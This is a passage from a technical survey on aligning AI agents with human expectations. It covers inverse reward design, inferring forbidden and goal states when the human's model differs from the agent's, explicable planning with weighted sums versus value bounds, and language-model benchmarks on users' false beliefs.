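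The impossibility returns when the agent has to visit two states. Suppose a robot must inspect a kitchen and a pantry. It can enter either from the hall but cannot return to the hall, and the door between the two rooms works in only one direction, so the robot has to stay in the second room it visits. The human believes the door leads from the kitchen to the pantry, but it actually leads from the pantry to the kitchen. If rewards depend only on the room, visiting both rooms beats going straight to the second and staying there exactly when the first room has the higher reward. The first room is the kitchen in the human's model and the pantry in the agent's, so no reward makes visiting both rooms the better plan in both models.

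Even in this example, a reward for "both rooms inspected" works in both models if the state also records which rooms the robot has visited. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention that states can be extended like this to track past visits. The theorem is therefore partly about what a reward can express, and a rich enough description of the task removes the obstacle. But someone who is sure which way the door opens has little reason to write the more elaborate reward.

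### What this does to inverse reward design

Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the reward that a designer writes as evidence about the reward she meant. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the amount of grass or dirt on a route. The designer has in mind a training environment $\tilde M$ and writes proxy weights $\tilde w$. The method assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, as judged by her true weights $w^*$:

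$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top} \phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a route the robot might take under the proxy, $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along it, and $\beta$ sets how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate $w^*$. Two rewards that would have produced the same behaviour in training are equally plausible, whichever one she wrote. In the lava example, the designer's training environment contains no lava, so her proxy is no evidence that she is indifferent to it. The robot stays uncertain about lava and avoids it by planning cautiously.

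An exact calculation would have to solve a planning problem for every proxy she could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by either sampling a limited number of alternative proxies or treating the behaviour the proxy produces in training as $\beta$ demonstrations by an expert. They tested the method in small grid worlds with grass, dirt, targets and, only at test time, lava. In some versions, two sensors that always agreed in training disagreed at test time, and a robot that took the proxy literally went to cells that registered as targets on only one sensor. The robot with inverse reward design went to a target that registered on both, and it did much better than the literal robot overall.

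Mechergui and Sreedharan's case against methods of this kind is too broad. They argue that their theorem rules these methods out because each looks for one reward that fits both the intended and the actual environment. That holds for the kitchen and pantry if rewards depend only on the room. But inverse reward design attaches rewards to states, so an agent using it could infer that the supervisor values the safe end state and then press the right switch, provided that it used her mistaken model as the training environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also assumes a single true reward, defined on outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. The switch example is consistent with that assumption, and so is the two-room example if an outcome includes everything that happened along the way.

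### From the reward back to the expectations

The agent sees the reward but not the expectation set. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm infers the expectation set from the reward. It handles only two kinds of expectation, that the agent must never visit certain states (*forbidden* states) and that it must visit certain others (*goal* states). It also assumes that the human expects the agent to follow some optimal policy, and that the agent knows the human's model.

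If her reward is human-sufficient, no optimal policy in her model visits a forbidden state, and every optimal policy visits every goal state. The agent can therefore treat any state that no optimal policy visits as possibly forbidden, and any state that they all visit as a possible goal. The set of possibly forbidden states is usually large, since it includes everything off the best routes and everything she thinks the agent can't reach. Inferring forbidden states directly from low rewards and goals from high ones would be less reliable, because people often reward intermediate steps to guide the agent and may give no penalty to a state they think is out of reach.

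The agent finds the candidates with *linear programs*, which maximise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The variables are the occupancy frequencies $x(s,a)$, and the main constraint makes them consistent with the dynamics:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s,s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\, T_H(s \mid s',a')$$

The term $\delta(s,s_0)$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, and the sum on the right is the discounted flow into $s$. Another constraint requires the policy to be optimal in the human's model. To test whether a state may be forbidden, the agent adds a bonus for visiting it. If the state's frequency is still 0, no optimal policy visits it. To test whether a state may be a goal, the agent requires its frequency to be 0. If the program then has no solution, every optimal policy visits that state.

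Another linear program, now with the agent's dynamics, finds a policy that goes against as few candidates as possible. Each candidate state $i$ gets a slack variable $d_i \ge 0$ that measures the conflict, and the program minimises the sum of these variables. For a possibly forbidden state the constraint is $x(s_i) = d_i$, so any visit counts as a conflict. For a possible goal the published constraint is

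$$x(s_j) + d_j \ge 0$$

This constraint excludes nothing, because frequencies and slack variables are never negative. It holds even if the agent never goes near the goal. The final NeurIPS version still contains it, and the later constraint for goals that the user has confirmed has the same zero. As written, a robot that stays where it is would satisfy the program, as long as it can wait there. The agent did ask questions in the reported runs, which suggests that the code was stricter than the formula.

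The right-hand side must be a small positive number $\varepsilon$, because a linear program can't use a strict ">". If the agent first reaches a state after $n$ steps with probability $p$, that state has a frequency of at least $p\gamma^n$, so $\varepsilon$ should be no larger than $p\gamma^n$ for the slowest acceptable route. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a goal that the agent is certain to reach after 20 steps needs an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.36. But a very small $\varepsilon$ admits a policy that chooses at random and rarely heads for the goal. The definition also allows this, because a policy that reaches the goal one time in a thousand satisfies "$> 0$". The program also leaves out the reward, so it doesn't select for quick or low-penalty routes among the policies that meet the expectations.

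If all the slack variables are zero, the agent follows the policy. Otherwise, it asks the user whether it needs to avoid or visit the states in conflict. Each "yes" becomes a firm constraint, and each "no" removes the state from the candidates. The agent then solves the program again. The process always ends because the agent asks about each state at most once.

In the handover, the best policy in the person's model puts the box near her, so "box near" is a possible goal, while "box far off", "cup on its side" and "base moved" may be forbidden. With a small $\varepsilon$, waiting conflicts least, so the robot first asks whether the box has to be near her. She says yes. Near placement now conflicts least, because it tips the cup only one time in ten. The robot asks whether it must avoid tipping the cup, and she says yes again. It then asks about the remaining conflict, moving the base, which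 she doesn't mind. After these three questions, the robot can drive round and place the box near her, the compromise that scored well in both models.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also describe a version for people who don't always find the best policy. The agent considers every policy above a certain value in the human's model, not just the optimal ones. A state may be forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it, and may be a goal if at least one visits it, so there are more candidates and probably more questions. The cut-off is a kind of value bound, but the agent uses it to interpret the human, not to limit its own plan.

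### Results on grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, with four grid sizes for each and five random layouts per size. The agent had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen states. A simulated user answered every question correctly. The table gives averages for the largest grid in each domain.

| Domain and grid | What the human has wrong | Questions | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by the simplified baseline |
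|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway, 11 × 11 | Doesn't know of a movable walkway | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | The obstacles | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms, 12 × 12 | Thinks some doors may be off limits | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle, 11 × 11 | Where each kind of terrain is | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9 × 9 | Which paths are open | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Across all grid sizes, the algorithm's average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.3, far fewer than the number of states (an 11 × 11 grid, for example, has 121 cells). The number varied a lot between layouts, and on the 9 × 9 walkway the standard deviation (4.8) was larger than the mean (4.5).

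The first baseline, minimax-regret querying, also asks the user which side effects matter. It solved none of the problems within 30 minutes because the number of candidate policies it had to compute grows exponentially. The second baseline, a modified form of inverse reward design, skipped the probabilistic inference. It gave a high reward to every possible goal and a negative reward to every possibly forbidden state, then planned with those rewards. It took less than a second but broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

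This comparison provides little evidence about inverse reward design itself, because the baseline had neither the inference over rewards nor the cautious planning. The baseline couldn't ask questions either, whereas the proposed algorithm could ask a user who knew the right answer. The algorithm's zero violations are a result of its design rather than an experimental finding. The tasks also fall outside the theorem because they have one goal and rewards attached to states, so a single reward would work in both models whenever the task is possible in both. The experiment tests whether an agent can recover from missing penalties, which is probably the more common problem.

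The guarantee requires the agent to know its own dynamics, the human's model and how she expects it to plan. The two models must have the same states, or at least a mapping from the agent's states to hers. She must be able to judge any state the agent asks about, and she must answer truthfully. Her reward must also be human-sufficient. If she overlooked an optimal policy that passes through a forbidden state, that state never becomes a candidate, so the agent never asks about it. Most violations of these assumptions would go unnoticed, because the agent would still report a policy that meets every expectation. Knowing the human's model is perhaps the most demanding requirement, and other researchers try to learn that model from feedback.

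### When the human supplies a goal and a plan

A reward is indirect evidence of what someone expects. A plan they propose can be more direct evidence, even if the agent can't carry it out. The robot in the tea example learns from the user's ladder plan in this way. The 2024 version of *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan) develops the method for deterministic planning, where every action has one certain result and a goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end.

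The user states some facts $G_H$ as her goal, but her full goal $G^*$ may contain more. The stated goal is *misaligned* if the robot has a plan that achieves $G_H$ without achieving $G^*$. Her own plan, run in her own model, is assumed to end in a state that contains all of $G^*$, so that state is an upper limit on what she might want. If the robot can achieve everything in that state, it doesn't need to ask her anything, but it may do unnecessary work because the state includes side effects of her plan that she doesn't care about.

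If the robot can't achieve the whole state, it asks about individual facts, starting with those whose answers are likely to be most useful. Usefulness depends partly on the probability that a fact belongs to her goal, which the robot estimates by checking whether the fact would explain the length of her plan. For example, if she fetched a ladder that she didn't need just to make tea, she may want the good leaves. If her plan has cost $C(\pi_H)$, and the lowest-cost plan in her model that also achieves fact $f$ has cost $C(\hat\pi_f)$, the probability is proportional to $e^{-\beta |C(\pi_H) - C(\hat\pi_f)|}$.

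Direct questions such as "Is that all you want?" would not work, since she doesn't know what she has left out. For example, nobody specifies that tea should contain water, though she could answer a question about water if the robot asked one.

Mechergui and Sreedharan show that, even without rewards or chance, deciding whether a suitable plan exists within a given number of questions is at least as hard as classical planning, and so is PSPACE-hard. They prove this by taking any planning problem and giving the human a false model in which one magic action achieves the goal immediately. Her plan is then no help to the robot, which has to solve the original problem by itself.

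The algorithm was tested on 25 problems from planning competitions. One fact was removed from each goal to get the stated goal, and the human's model was made by deleting some preconditions and effects at random. In 13 problems the robot needed no questions. In the other 12, it asked between 28% and 95% as many questions as a robot that checked every fact. The reduction was smallest in Blocksworld, where there were only three to eight facts to ask about. All the runs took less than 35 seconds on average, which is fast enough for the method to be usable. Random deletions are a crude imitation of what people misunderstand, so the results don't establish how many questions a real user would face.

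### Goals that seem too obvious to mention

People also leave out things they think are bound to happen. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of omission, using the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. She may be looking forward to both, but has no reason to say so, because every route she knows includes them. If an agent sends her by metro, she reaches the museum but misses the river and the walk.

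Tulli and colleagues call a state a *bottleneck* if every path to the goal passes through it. They assume that any unstated subgoals are bottlenecks in the human's model, though not necessarily in the agent's. Their method starts with a possibly infinite set of models the human might have, whereas the expectation-alignment algorithm requires exact knowledge of the human's beliefs.

The method can handle an infinite set of models because bottlenecks depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Ignoring the probabilities leaves only finitely many different models. The method tests each state by adding a large penalty for visiting it and a small reward for reaching the goal. If the best policy still has a positive value, some path to the goal avoids the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck. The bottlenecks from all the models together are the candidate subgoals.

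The agent next works out which combinations of candidates it can achieve in its own model. It then plans its questions by solving another MDP, in which each state is the set of answers so far, each action is a question about one candidate, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The questioning stops when the agent can achieve all the remaining candidates together, or when it can't achieve the ones the user has confirmed. Tulli and colleagues prove that the agent minimizes the expected number of questions by starting with candidates it can't achieve at all. A "yes" to any of these ends the questioning immediately, and the agent would have to ask about each of them anyway before it could promise success.

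The 2025 preprint of the study compares this strategy with asking about every candidate in mazes, four-room grids, and grids with puddles or rocks. On 4 × 4 grids, the strategy needed 2.0–3.3 questions instead of 3.7–4.8. On 8 × 8 grids, it needed about 3.2 instead of 11.6, except in the four-room grids, where asking about every candidate also took 3.2. There were three trials per configuration and no human participants. Preparing the questions took more than five minutes on the 8 × 8 grids, so exact planning may be too slow for tasks of a realistic size.

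### Language models and mistaken requests

None of these algorithms has been tried on instructions in ordinary language, which is how most people now tell AI systems what to do. A request to a chatbot has no reward function and no explicit human model, but it can still rest on a false belief.

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer whose code fails because Python cannot find a package. He asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but in a different Python environment from the one running his program. Reinstalling it there would do exactly what he asked and leave the error in place.

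Software engineers examined 100 real sessions with coding agents to see how common this is. In 47, the user's first instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both, and following it literally would not have finished the job. The engineers traced 42 of the 47 to the user's limited view of the project or to his preferences and assumptions. The agents followed the flawed instruction literally in 22 cases. In 16, they asked for clarification but stayed within the user's mistaken picture of the problem. They noticed the gap and acted on it in only 9. The sample contained only sessions with more than eight turns, which may be the ones where something had already gone wrong, so 47% could be too high for coding requests in general.

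The BASIS benchmark has 390 cases about software, personal preferences, culture and education. For each case, a language model wrote a scenario in which the user's request follows from a false belief. In one, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One tested model suggested egg yolk or cornstarch to bind the mixture, while another explained that the paste shouldn't go into the pot like that.

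Ruan and colleagues scored six models on how well they identified the user's belief and how well they solved the real problem. In the *separate* condition, the model handled the two tasks as unrelated questions. In the *guided* condition, it had to infer the user's belief and background first and then use them in its solution. The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the four subjects.

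| Model | Belief, separate | Solution, separate | Solution, guided | Solution, guided, after 10 turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45 | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 26 | 5 | 11 | 28 |

Every model gave better solutions on average when it had to consider the user's belief first. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not have the same effect, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 24 to 26. Correct information about the user's belief and background generally improved the solutions, while information from a different case made them worse. Seeing more of the interaction helped most, presumably because it contained evidence about the real problem as well as the user.

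These results suggest that part of the difficulty is using an inference that a model can already make. Every case in the benchmark contains a false belief, so the results don't show how often a model would wrongly suspect a user who was right, and a model that always challenged the request might do well. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the six models under test, scored the answers, although it agreed with human raters on 83–87% of a sample. By the time of the study, OpenAI and Anthropic had also released stronger models than the ones it tested.

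ExpectBench measures something closer to unstated wishes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, use the same term as Mechergui and Sreedharan but don't model what the user believes about the system. They took 12,000 examples from a collection of 4.8 million real conversations and extracted 34,876 expectations from the follow-up messages, in which users correct an answer or ask for something missing. Models then answered the original request without seeing the follow-ups, and a judge rated how well each answer met each expectation, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

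GPT-4o scored highest of the six models, averaging 2.72. The other five, all small open models, scored between 2.00 and 2.69. Li and colleagues also asked the models to predict users' expectations from the first request. Users revealed about three expectations each, but the best model found only around 40% of them with ten guesses. The models met expectations about coherence and consistency more often than expectations about practicality or following the user's constraints. Li and colleagues also trained a small added module to pass on a summary of likely expectations, leaving the main model unchanged. This raised one model's average from 2.17 to 2.37 and another's from 2.39 to 2.50.

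All six models are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The selection also makes low scores likely, since each expectation is something the first answer in the original conversation failed to provide. Some follow-ups may express wishes the user formed only after reading that answer, which no model could have inferred from the request.

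## How does a bound on value limit what the agent may do?

An agent that has both models can give up some value in its own model to gain value in the human's, but it needs a rule for how much to give up. Early work on explicable planning used a weighted sum of the two values. Safe explicable planning replaces the weight with a bound on the agent's value.

### The weighted sum

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced explicable plans with the example of darkening a room, looked for the plan that minimises

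$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi_H)$$

The objective is a linear combination of the plan's cost in the robot's model and its distance from the plan the human expects, with $\alpha$ as the weight. Sreedharan and colleagues use a linear combination in their book to keep the formulation simple.

Gong and Zhang took the idea to MDPs. Their agent maximises its return plus $\lambda$ times an explicability score. The score compares how likely each course of events is under the agent's policy with how likely it is under the human's expectations. It is 0 if the two match exactly and negative otherwise. Hanni and colleagues use a simpler score, the policy's value in the human's model. With that score, the weighted sum is

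$$V_A^\pi + \lambda V_H^\pi$$

In the handover, far placement is worth 100 to the agent and 30 in the human's model. The detour is worth 88 to the agent and 85 in the human's model, and near placement is worth 40 and 100. The table gives the weighted sums of these values for three weights.

| Policy | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far placement | **103** | 130 | 220 |
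| Detour | 96.5 | **173** | 428 |
| Near placement | 50 | 140 | **440** |

The robot chooses the detour over far placement when $55\lambda > 12$, or when the weight $\lambda$ is above about 0.22. It chooses near placement over the detour, putting the box beside the full cup, when $15\lambda > 48$, or when $\lambda$ is above 3.2.

These limits depend on the units of the human's rewards. If every reward in her model were ten times as large, she would expect the same behaviour, because the policies would still rank in the same order. But the robot would take the detour only for weights between about 0.022 and 0.32, so with $\lambda = 1$ it would switch to near placement. Hanni and colleagues object to the weighted sum mainly because a single tuning parameter trades off two quantities on different scales. The sum also doesn't limit how far the agent's own value can fall.

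The weight does limit the agent's loss, but only indirectly. Whatever policy $\pi$ the agent chooses, its sum is at least as high as that of the agent's best policy $\pi_A$. Rearranging gives

$$V_A^{\pi_A} - V_A^\pi \;\le\; \lambda\,(V_H^\pi - V_H^{\pi_A}) \;\le\; \lambda \cdot \text{Loss}_H$$

The human's loss in the handover is 70, so a designer who wants to guarantee that the agent gives up at most 15 points would need a weight of at most $15/70$, or 0.214. That is just too small for the robot to choose the detour, so it would choose far placement even though the detour would give up only 12 points. The designer would also have to know the human's loss beforehand, and that loss changes from task to task. The underlying problem, as Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) describe it in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, is that a high enough explicability score can compensate for poor task performance.

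### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose the person thinks the robot drives very slowly, so the detour is worth only 40 in her model instead of 85. The detour is still a reasonable compromise, since compared with far placement it gains 10 points in her model and loses 12 in the agent's. But the weight must now be above 1.2 for the detour to beat far placement and below 0.8 for it to beat near placement, so no weight selects it.

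The reason is that a robot can do better than the detour by choosing randomly between the other two policies. If it chooses far placement with probability 0.8 and near placement with probability 0.2, it earns on average 88 in the agent's model and 44 in the human's, while the detour earns 88 and 40. This mixture therefore has a higher weighted sum than the detour for every positive weight. Its sum is an average of the sums for far and near placement, so at least one of those must also beat the detour.

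*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same failure in tasks with several rewards. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. Maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards can miss some of these policies if the agent must act deterministically, but can reach them all if it may randomize its actions. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that randomizing makes the set of achievable value combinations convex, so every Pareto optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum.

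The weight is still hard to use when random policies are allowed. In the altered handover, near placement, far placement and every mixture of the two have equal sums at $\lambda = 6/7$. A planner with that weight might return the mixture with values 88 and 44, or near placement. At a slightly different weight, it would return one of the two pure policies. Qiu and colleagues likewise find that the weights can give poor control over the solution.

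Both results also assume that all the rewards share the same dynamics, so a policy has one set of occupancy frequencies and all its values are linear functions of them. If the human and the agent disagree about the dynamics, the same policy has different frequencies in each model, and the argument doesn't apply directly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines, for each class of policies, whether weighted sums over several models can reach every Pareto-optimal policy in that class, without assuming that the single-model answer still holds.

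Using fixed weights to combine rewards faces a different obstacle when priorities change with the situation. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider a partly self-driving car whose driver wants the quickest route when alert and the least tiring one when tired. They then construct a four-state task in which the right policy under such priorities is to stay put in every state. In two of the states, this requires a weight of exactly one third on the first reward and a suitable tie-breaking rule, but the other two require a weight of exactly two thirds, so no single choice of weights can produce the policy.

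### A floor under the agent's value

Safe explicable planning keeps the two values apart. Hanni and colleagues define it as the problem of finding a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi V_H^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_A^\pi(s) \ge \delta\, V_A^*(s) \;\text{ for every state } s$$

Here $V_A^*(s)$ is the highest value any policy can achieve from state $s$ in the agent's model, and the designer chooses the share $\delta$, which is above 0 and at most 1. The definition covers only deterministic policies that always take the same action in the same state. The agent may use only policies that satisfy the bound, and it chooses among them by their value in the human's model.

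The best value from the start of the handover is 100, so the floor there is $100\delta$:

| $\delta$ | Lowest value allowed | Policies allowed | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | Far | Far |
| 0.85 | 85 | Far, detour | Detour |
| 0.4 | 40 | Far, detour, near | Near |

The robot takes the detour for any $\delta$ above 0.40 and up to 0.88. Multiplying the human's rewards by 10 doesn't change this, because her values are used only to rank the allowed policies. The bound also lets the robot choose the compromise that no weight could select. With $\delta = 0.85$ and the detour worth 40 in the human's model, the bound rules out near placement, and the robot chooses the detour over far placement, which is worth 30.

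Earlier work on explicable planning contained a form of this idea. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) defines an explicable plan using the unweighted sum of its cost and its distance from the expected plan. However, the paper's search algorithm takes a maximum cost as an input and looks for increasingly explicable plans below it.

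Other researchers have used a similar floor for different purposes. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, wanted a medical decision system to offer a doctor several treatments instead of prescribing one. Their floor must hold even if the doctor always picks the worst treatment offered, so any choice is close enough to the best. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein let an agent give up a limited amount of its main objective to reduce negative side effects that its model overlooks. In all these cases, the designer decides how much value the agent may give up, and something outside the agent's main objective determines how it uses that allowance.

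Hanni and colleagues require the bound to hold in every state because the task might start anywhere, so it also holds from every step of a run onward. Suppose the gripper slips one time in a hundred and leaves the box on the edge of the table. A policy that abandons the box there earns 0 from that state, when picking it up again would earn nearly 100. Because the slip is rare, abandoning the box lowers the expected value at the start of the task by only about 1 point. A bound on the starting value alone would therefore allow this policy, but a bound on every state rules it out.

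Under this requirement, there may be no single best policy. Suppose a robot passes point A and then point B on its way to a reward of 100. At each point it can take a more familiar-looking path, which lowers its return by 10 in its own model. With $\delta = 0.85$, it can take the familiar path at only one of the two points. Taking it at A raises the human's value by 30 from A and by nothing from B, while taking it at B raises the human's value by 20 from both points. Each policy is better from one of the points, so neither dominates the other. The solution is therefore a Pareto set, from which the agent can choose by asking the user or by preferring simpler behaviour.

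### Choosing the share

Hanni and colleagues leave $\delta$ to the designer's experience, but suggest a way to estimate it. In the smaller of their two cliff worlds, the agent's best route runs along the edge and earns 94 in its own model, if discounting is ignored. The longest detour, which stays as far from the edge as possible, earns 90. The penalty for falling off is 100, so unsafe behaviour scores much lower than either route. They therefore propose $90/94$, or 0.957, as a starting point that the designer can adjust. The same rule gives 0.88 for the handover, if the detour is the lowest-scoring plan the designer would accept.

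This works if the designer can already tell which plans are acceptable and if those plans have values well separated from the values of dangerous plans. In the handover, the gap runs from 40 to 88, which leaves plenty of room for error. But a good share for one task may not suit another. The larger cliff world is 100 cells long and has a reward of 1,000 at the goal. By the same arithmetic, the route along the edge earns about 899 and the longest sensible detour 895, so the share would be 0.996. Hanni and colleagues tested several shares there, including 0.95. That share allows about 45 wasted steps, but the longest sensible detour adds only four.

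If the share is too high, the agent follows its own best plan and gains little from having the human's model. With $\delta = 0.9$, the robot in the handover scores 12 points more in its own model but 55 less in the human's. If the share is too low, the robot places the box near, which gains 15 in the human's model but loses 48 in the agent's and carries a one-in-ten chance of an electric shock. Setting the share too low is usually worse, so it would make sense to start with $\delta$ close to 1 and lower it in steps. Each step can only add policies to the allowed set, and the designer can inspect what the agent does with them.

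A small change in $\delta$ can change the kind of plan the agent chooses. In the experiment with the napkin and the vase, the robot drove round to the user's side when $\delta$ was 0.85, but first moved the vase out of the way when $\delta$ was 0.80. In the agent's model, moving the vase has a 5% chance of knocking it over. Hanni and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for delivering the napkin and −10 for hitting the vase, so this risk lowers the expected reward by only about 1 point, well within the fifth that the bound allows the robot to lose. With a reward of −50 for hitting the vase, the same risk would have lowered the expected reward by about 3 points, and the bound would have excluded the plan. A designer therefore has to choose $\delta$ and the size of the penalties together.

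### When the best value is negative

A floor set as a share of the best value makes sense only if that value is positive. Suppose the robot pays a fixed charge of 110 at the end of the handover. Far placement is now worth −10, the detour −22 and near placement −70. The order and the differences are the same as before, so the robot has no reason to behave differently. But with $\delta = 0.85$ the floor is $0.85 \times (-10) = -8.5$, which is higher than the best value, so no policy satisfies the bound. Lowering $\delta$, which should relax the bound, raises the floor further, to −4 for $\delta = 0.4$. Because the bound applies to every state, a single state with a negative best value leaves the problem without a solution.

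A fixed bonus causes the opposite problem. If the robot receives an extra 900 points however it delivers the box, near placement is worth 940 and far placement 1,000. A bound with $\delta = 0.9$, which previously allowed only far placement, now allows all three policies, and the robot chooses the dangerous one.

The definition doesn't rule out negative values, and they are common. Any task in which the agent only pays costs, such as time or fuel, has them. One remedy is to allow a fixed loss $d$ instead of a share:

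$$V_A^\pi(s) \ge V_A^*(s) - d$$

With $d = 15$, the floor in the handover is 85 without the charge and −25 with it. Both floors allow far placement and the detour but exclude near placement. Wray and colleagues use this kind of allowance for their car. The car's main objective is to minimise travel time, so its values are negative, and it may add up to 10 seconds to its expected travel time to use more roads on which it can drive itself.

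A fixed allowance, like $\lambda$, depends on units, but only the units of the agent's own rewards. The table shows which changes to the numbers could alter the agent's choice without changing either model's ranking of the policies.

| Rule | Add a constant to the agent's values | Multiply the agent's values by 10 | Multiply the human's values by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No effect | May alter the choice | May alter the choice |
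| Share of the best value | May alter the choice | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed allowance | No effect | May alter the choice | No effect |

An allowance of 15 points of abstract reward is hard to interpret, unlike one of ten seconds. The same allowance also applies from every state, so it can be trivial at the start of a long drive but large on the last block. A designer could avoid both difficulties by measuring the share from a reference policy instead of from zero. If near placement is the reference, for example, a floor set three quarters of the way from its value to the best value is 85, and adding a constant to every value shifts the floor by the same amount. The designer must then choose a reference policy, and that choice matters as much as the share.

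### Expected value and single runs

The bound applies to a policy's average result over many runs, so it does not separate a rare disaster from a small, predictable loss with the same average. Near placement has a value of 40 when the cup tips one time in ten. If the cup tipped only one time in fifty, its value would be $0.98 \times 100 - 0.02 \times 500 = 88$, the same as the detour's. With $\delta = 0.85$, the bound would then allow both. Near placement is worth more in the human's model, so the robot would choose it and spill the water about once in every fifty deliveries.

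Applying the bound in every state still allows the robot to risk tipping the cup. The value of the state just before the robot puts the box down is an average over the cup tipping and staying upright, and that average is high enough to satisfy the bound. Once the cup has tipped, the bound requires only that the robot do nearly as well as it still can.

Random policies would make matters worse. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.8 and the cup again tips one time in ten. Near placement is well below the floor of 80. But a policy that takes the detour five times in six and places the box near the other time has an expected value of

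$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 88 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 40 = 80$$

This random policy just satisfies the bound. In the human's model it is worth 87.5, compared with 85 for the detour alone, so a planner that could use random policies would prefer it. In one delivery out of six, the robot would then take an option that the bound would exclude if the robot always took it, and it would spill the water in one delivery out of sixty. Hanni and colleagues avoid this by considering only deterministic policies. The outcomes of the agent's actions can still be random, so this restriction doesn't affect the earlier example.

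A bound on the worst possible result would exclude near placement, however unlikely a spill was. It would also exclude any other plan with any chance of disaster, which may leave a robot in an ordinary kitchen with nothing it is allowed to do. Hanni and colleagues mention worst-case criteria and the variability of the agent's behaviour as subjects for future work.

### Whether low value means danger

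Hanni and colleagues openly assume that safety goes together with expected return in the agent's model, so that unsafe behaviour has a low value. Calling a policy "safe" because it satisfies the bound depends on this assumption.

Harmless behaviour can have a low value too. A robot that stands still and never delivers the box earns 0, so any $\delta > 0$ rules this out. A robot that moves so slowly that discounting removes most of the reward can also fall below the bound. Under the bound, the agent must therefore be useful as well as safe, and it may not stop even when stopping would be safest. Dangerous behaviour can also have a high value if the designer forgot to penalise the harm, in which case near placement would satisfy even $\delta = 1$.

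There is still a good deal to be said for the assumption. The designer writes the agent's reward and can make dangerous outcomes expensive, in which case the link between danger and low value holds by construction. Suppose a plan earns the best value $V^*$ unless an accident happens, which has probability $p$ and leads to a total of $-P$ instead. The plan satisfies the bound only if

$$p \le \frac{(1-\delta)\,V^*}{V^* + P}$$

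With $V^* = 100$, $\delta = 0.85$ and the handover's penalty of 500, the highest acceptable risk is 2.5%. A penalty of 5,000 lowers it to about 0.3%, and one of 50,000 to 0.03%. A designer who can specify a tolerable risk can therefore work out a penalty that enforces it. The method needs no separate measure of safety, since the agent already has to calculate the values.

However, large penalties bring back the problem of negative values. If even the safest plan has one chance in a thousand of an accident and the penalty is 200,000, the best value is about −100, and the bound rules out every plan. The formula also treats all lost value as risk. A plan that loses 12 points by driving round an obstacle is therefore allowed less risk than one that takes the shortest route, although the tolerable chance of an electric shock should be the same for both.

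Later work has moved away from the assumption. Hanni and colleagues (2025) write that tying safety to the return from the task is "not always feasible", and they give safety its own cost, although the limits on that cost still hold only on average. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of agents that plan with learned models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also list safety cost separately from reward. They point out that a model that predicts reward well may still fail to distinguish two situations that differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely.

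The survey also notes that, whatever the choice of $\delta$, an inaccurate model can make an unsafe action look acceptable. If the robot believes that the cup tips one time in fifty when the true figure is one in ten, it calculates a value of 88 for near placement and finds that the plan satisfies a bound of 0.85, but the plan's real value is 40.

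## How is a plan found that respects a bound across two models?

A value bound determines which policies the agent may use, but not how to find the best one. Checking every policy is rarely possible. With four actions in each of 16 states, there are $4^{16}$ deterministic policies, or about 4.3 billion. A standard method avoids this search when the human and the agent agree about what actions do. It doesn't work when they disagree, so Hanni and colleagues had to develop search algorithms for that case.

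### Planning when both models have the same dynamics

Suppose the two models have the same dynamics and discount factor and differ only in reward. The agent can then plan with a linear program over occupancy frequencies, the tool that Mechergui and Sreedharan use to infer expectations. The unknowns are the frequencies $x(s,a) \ge 0$ with which the policy takes each action in each state. The program maximises the value in the human's model:

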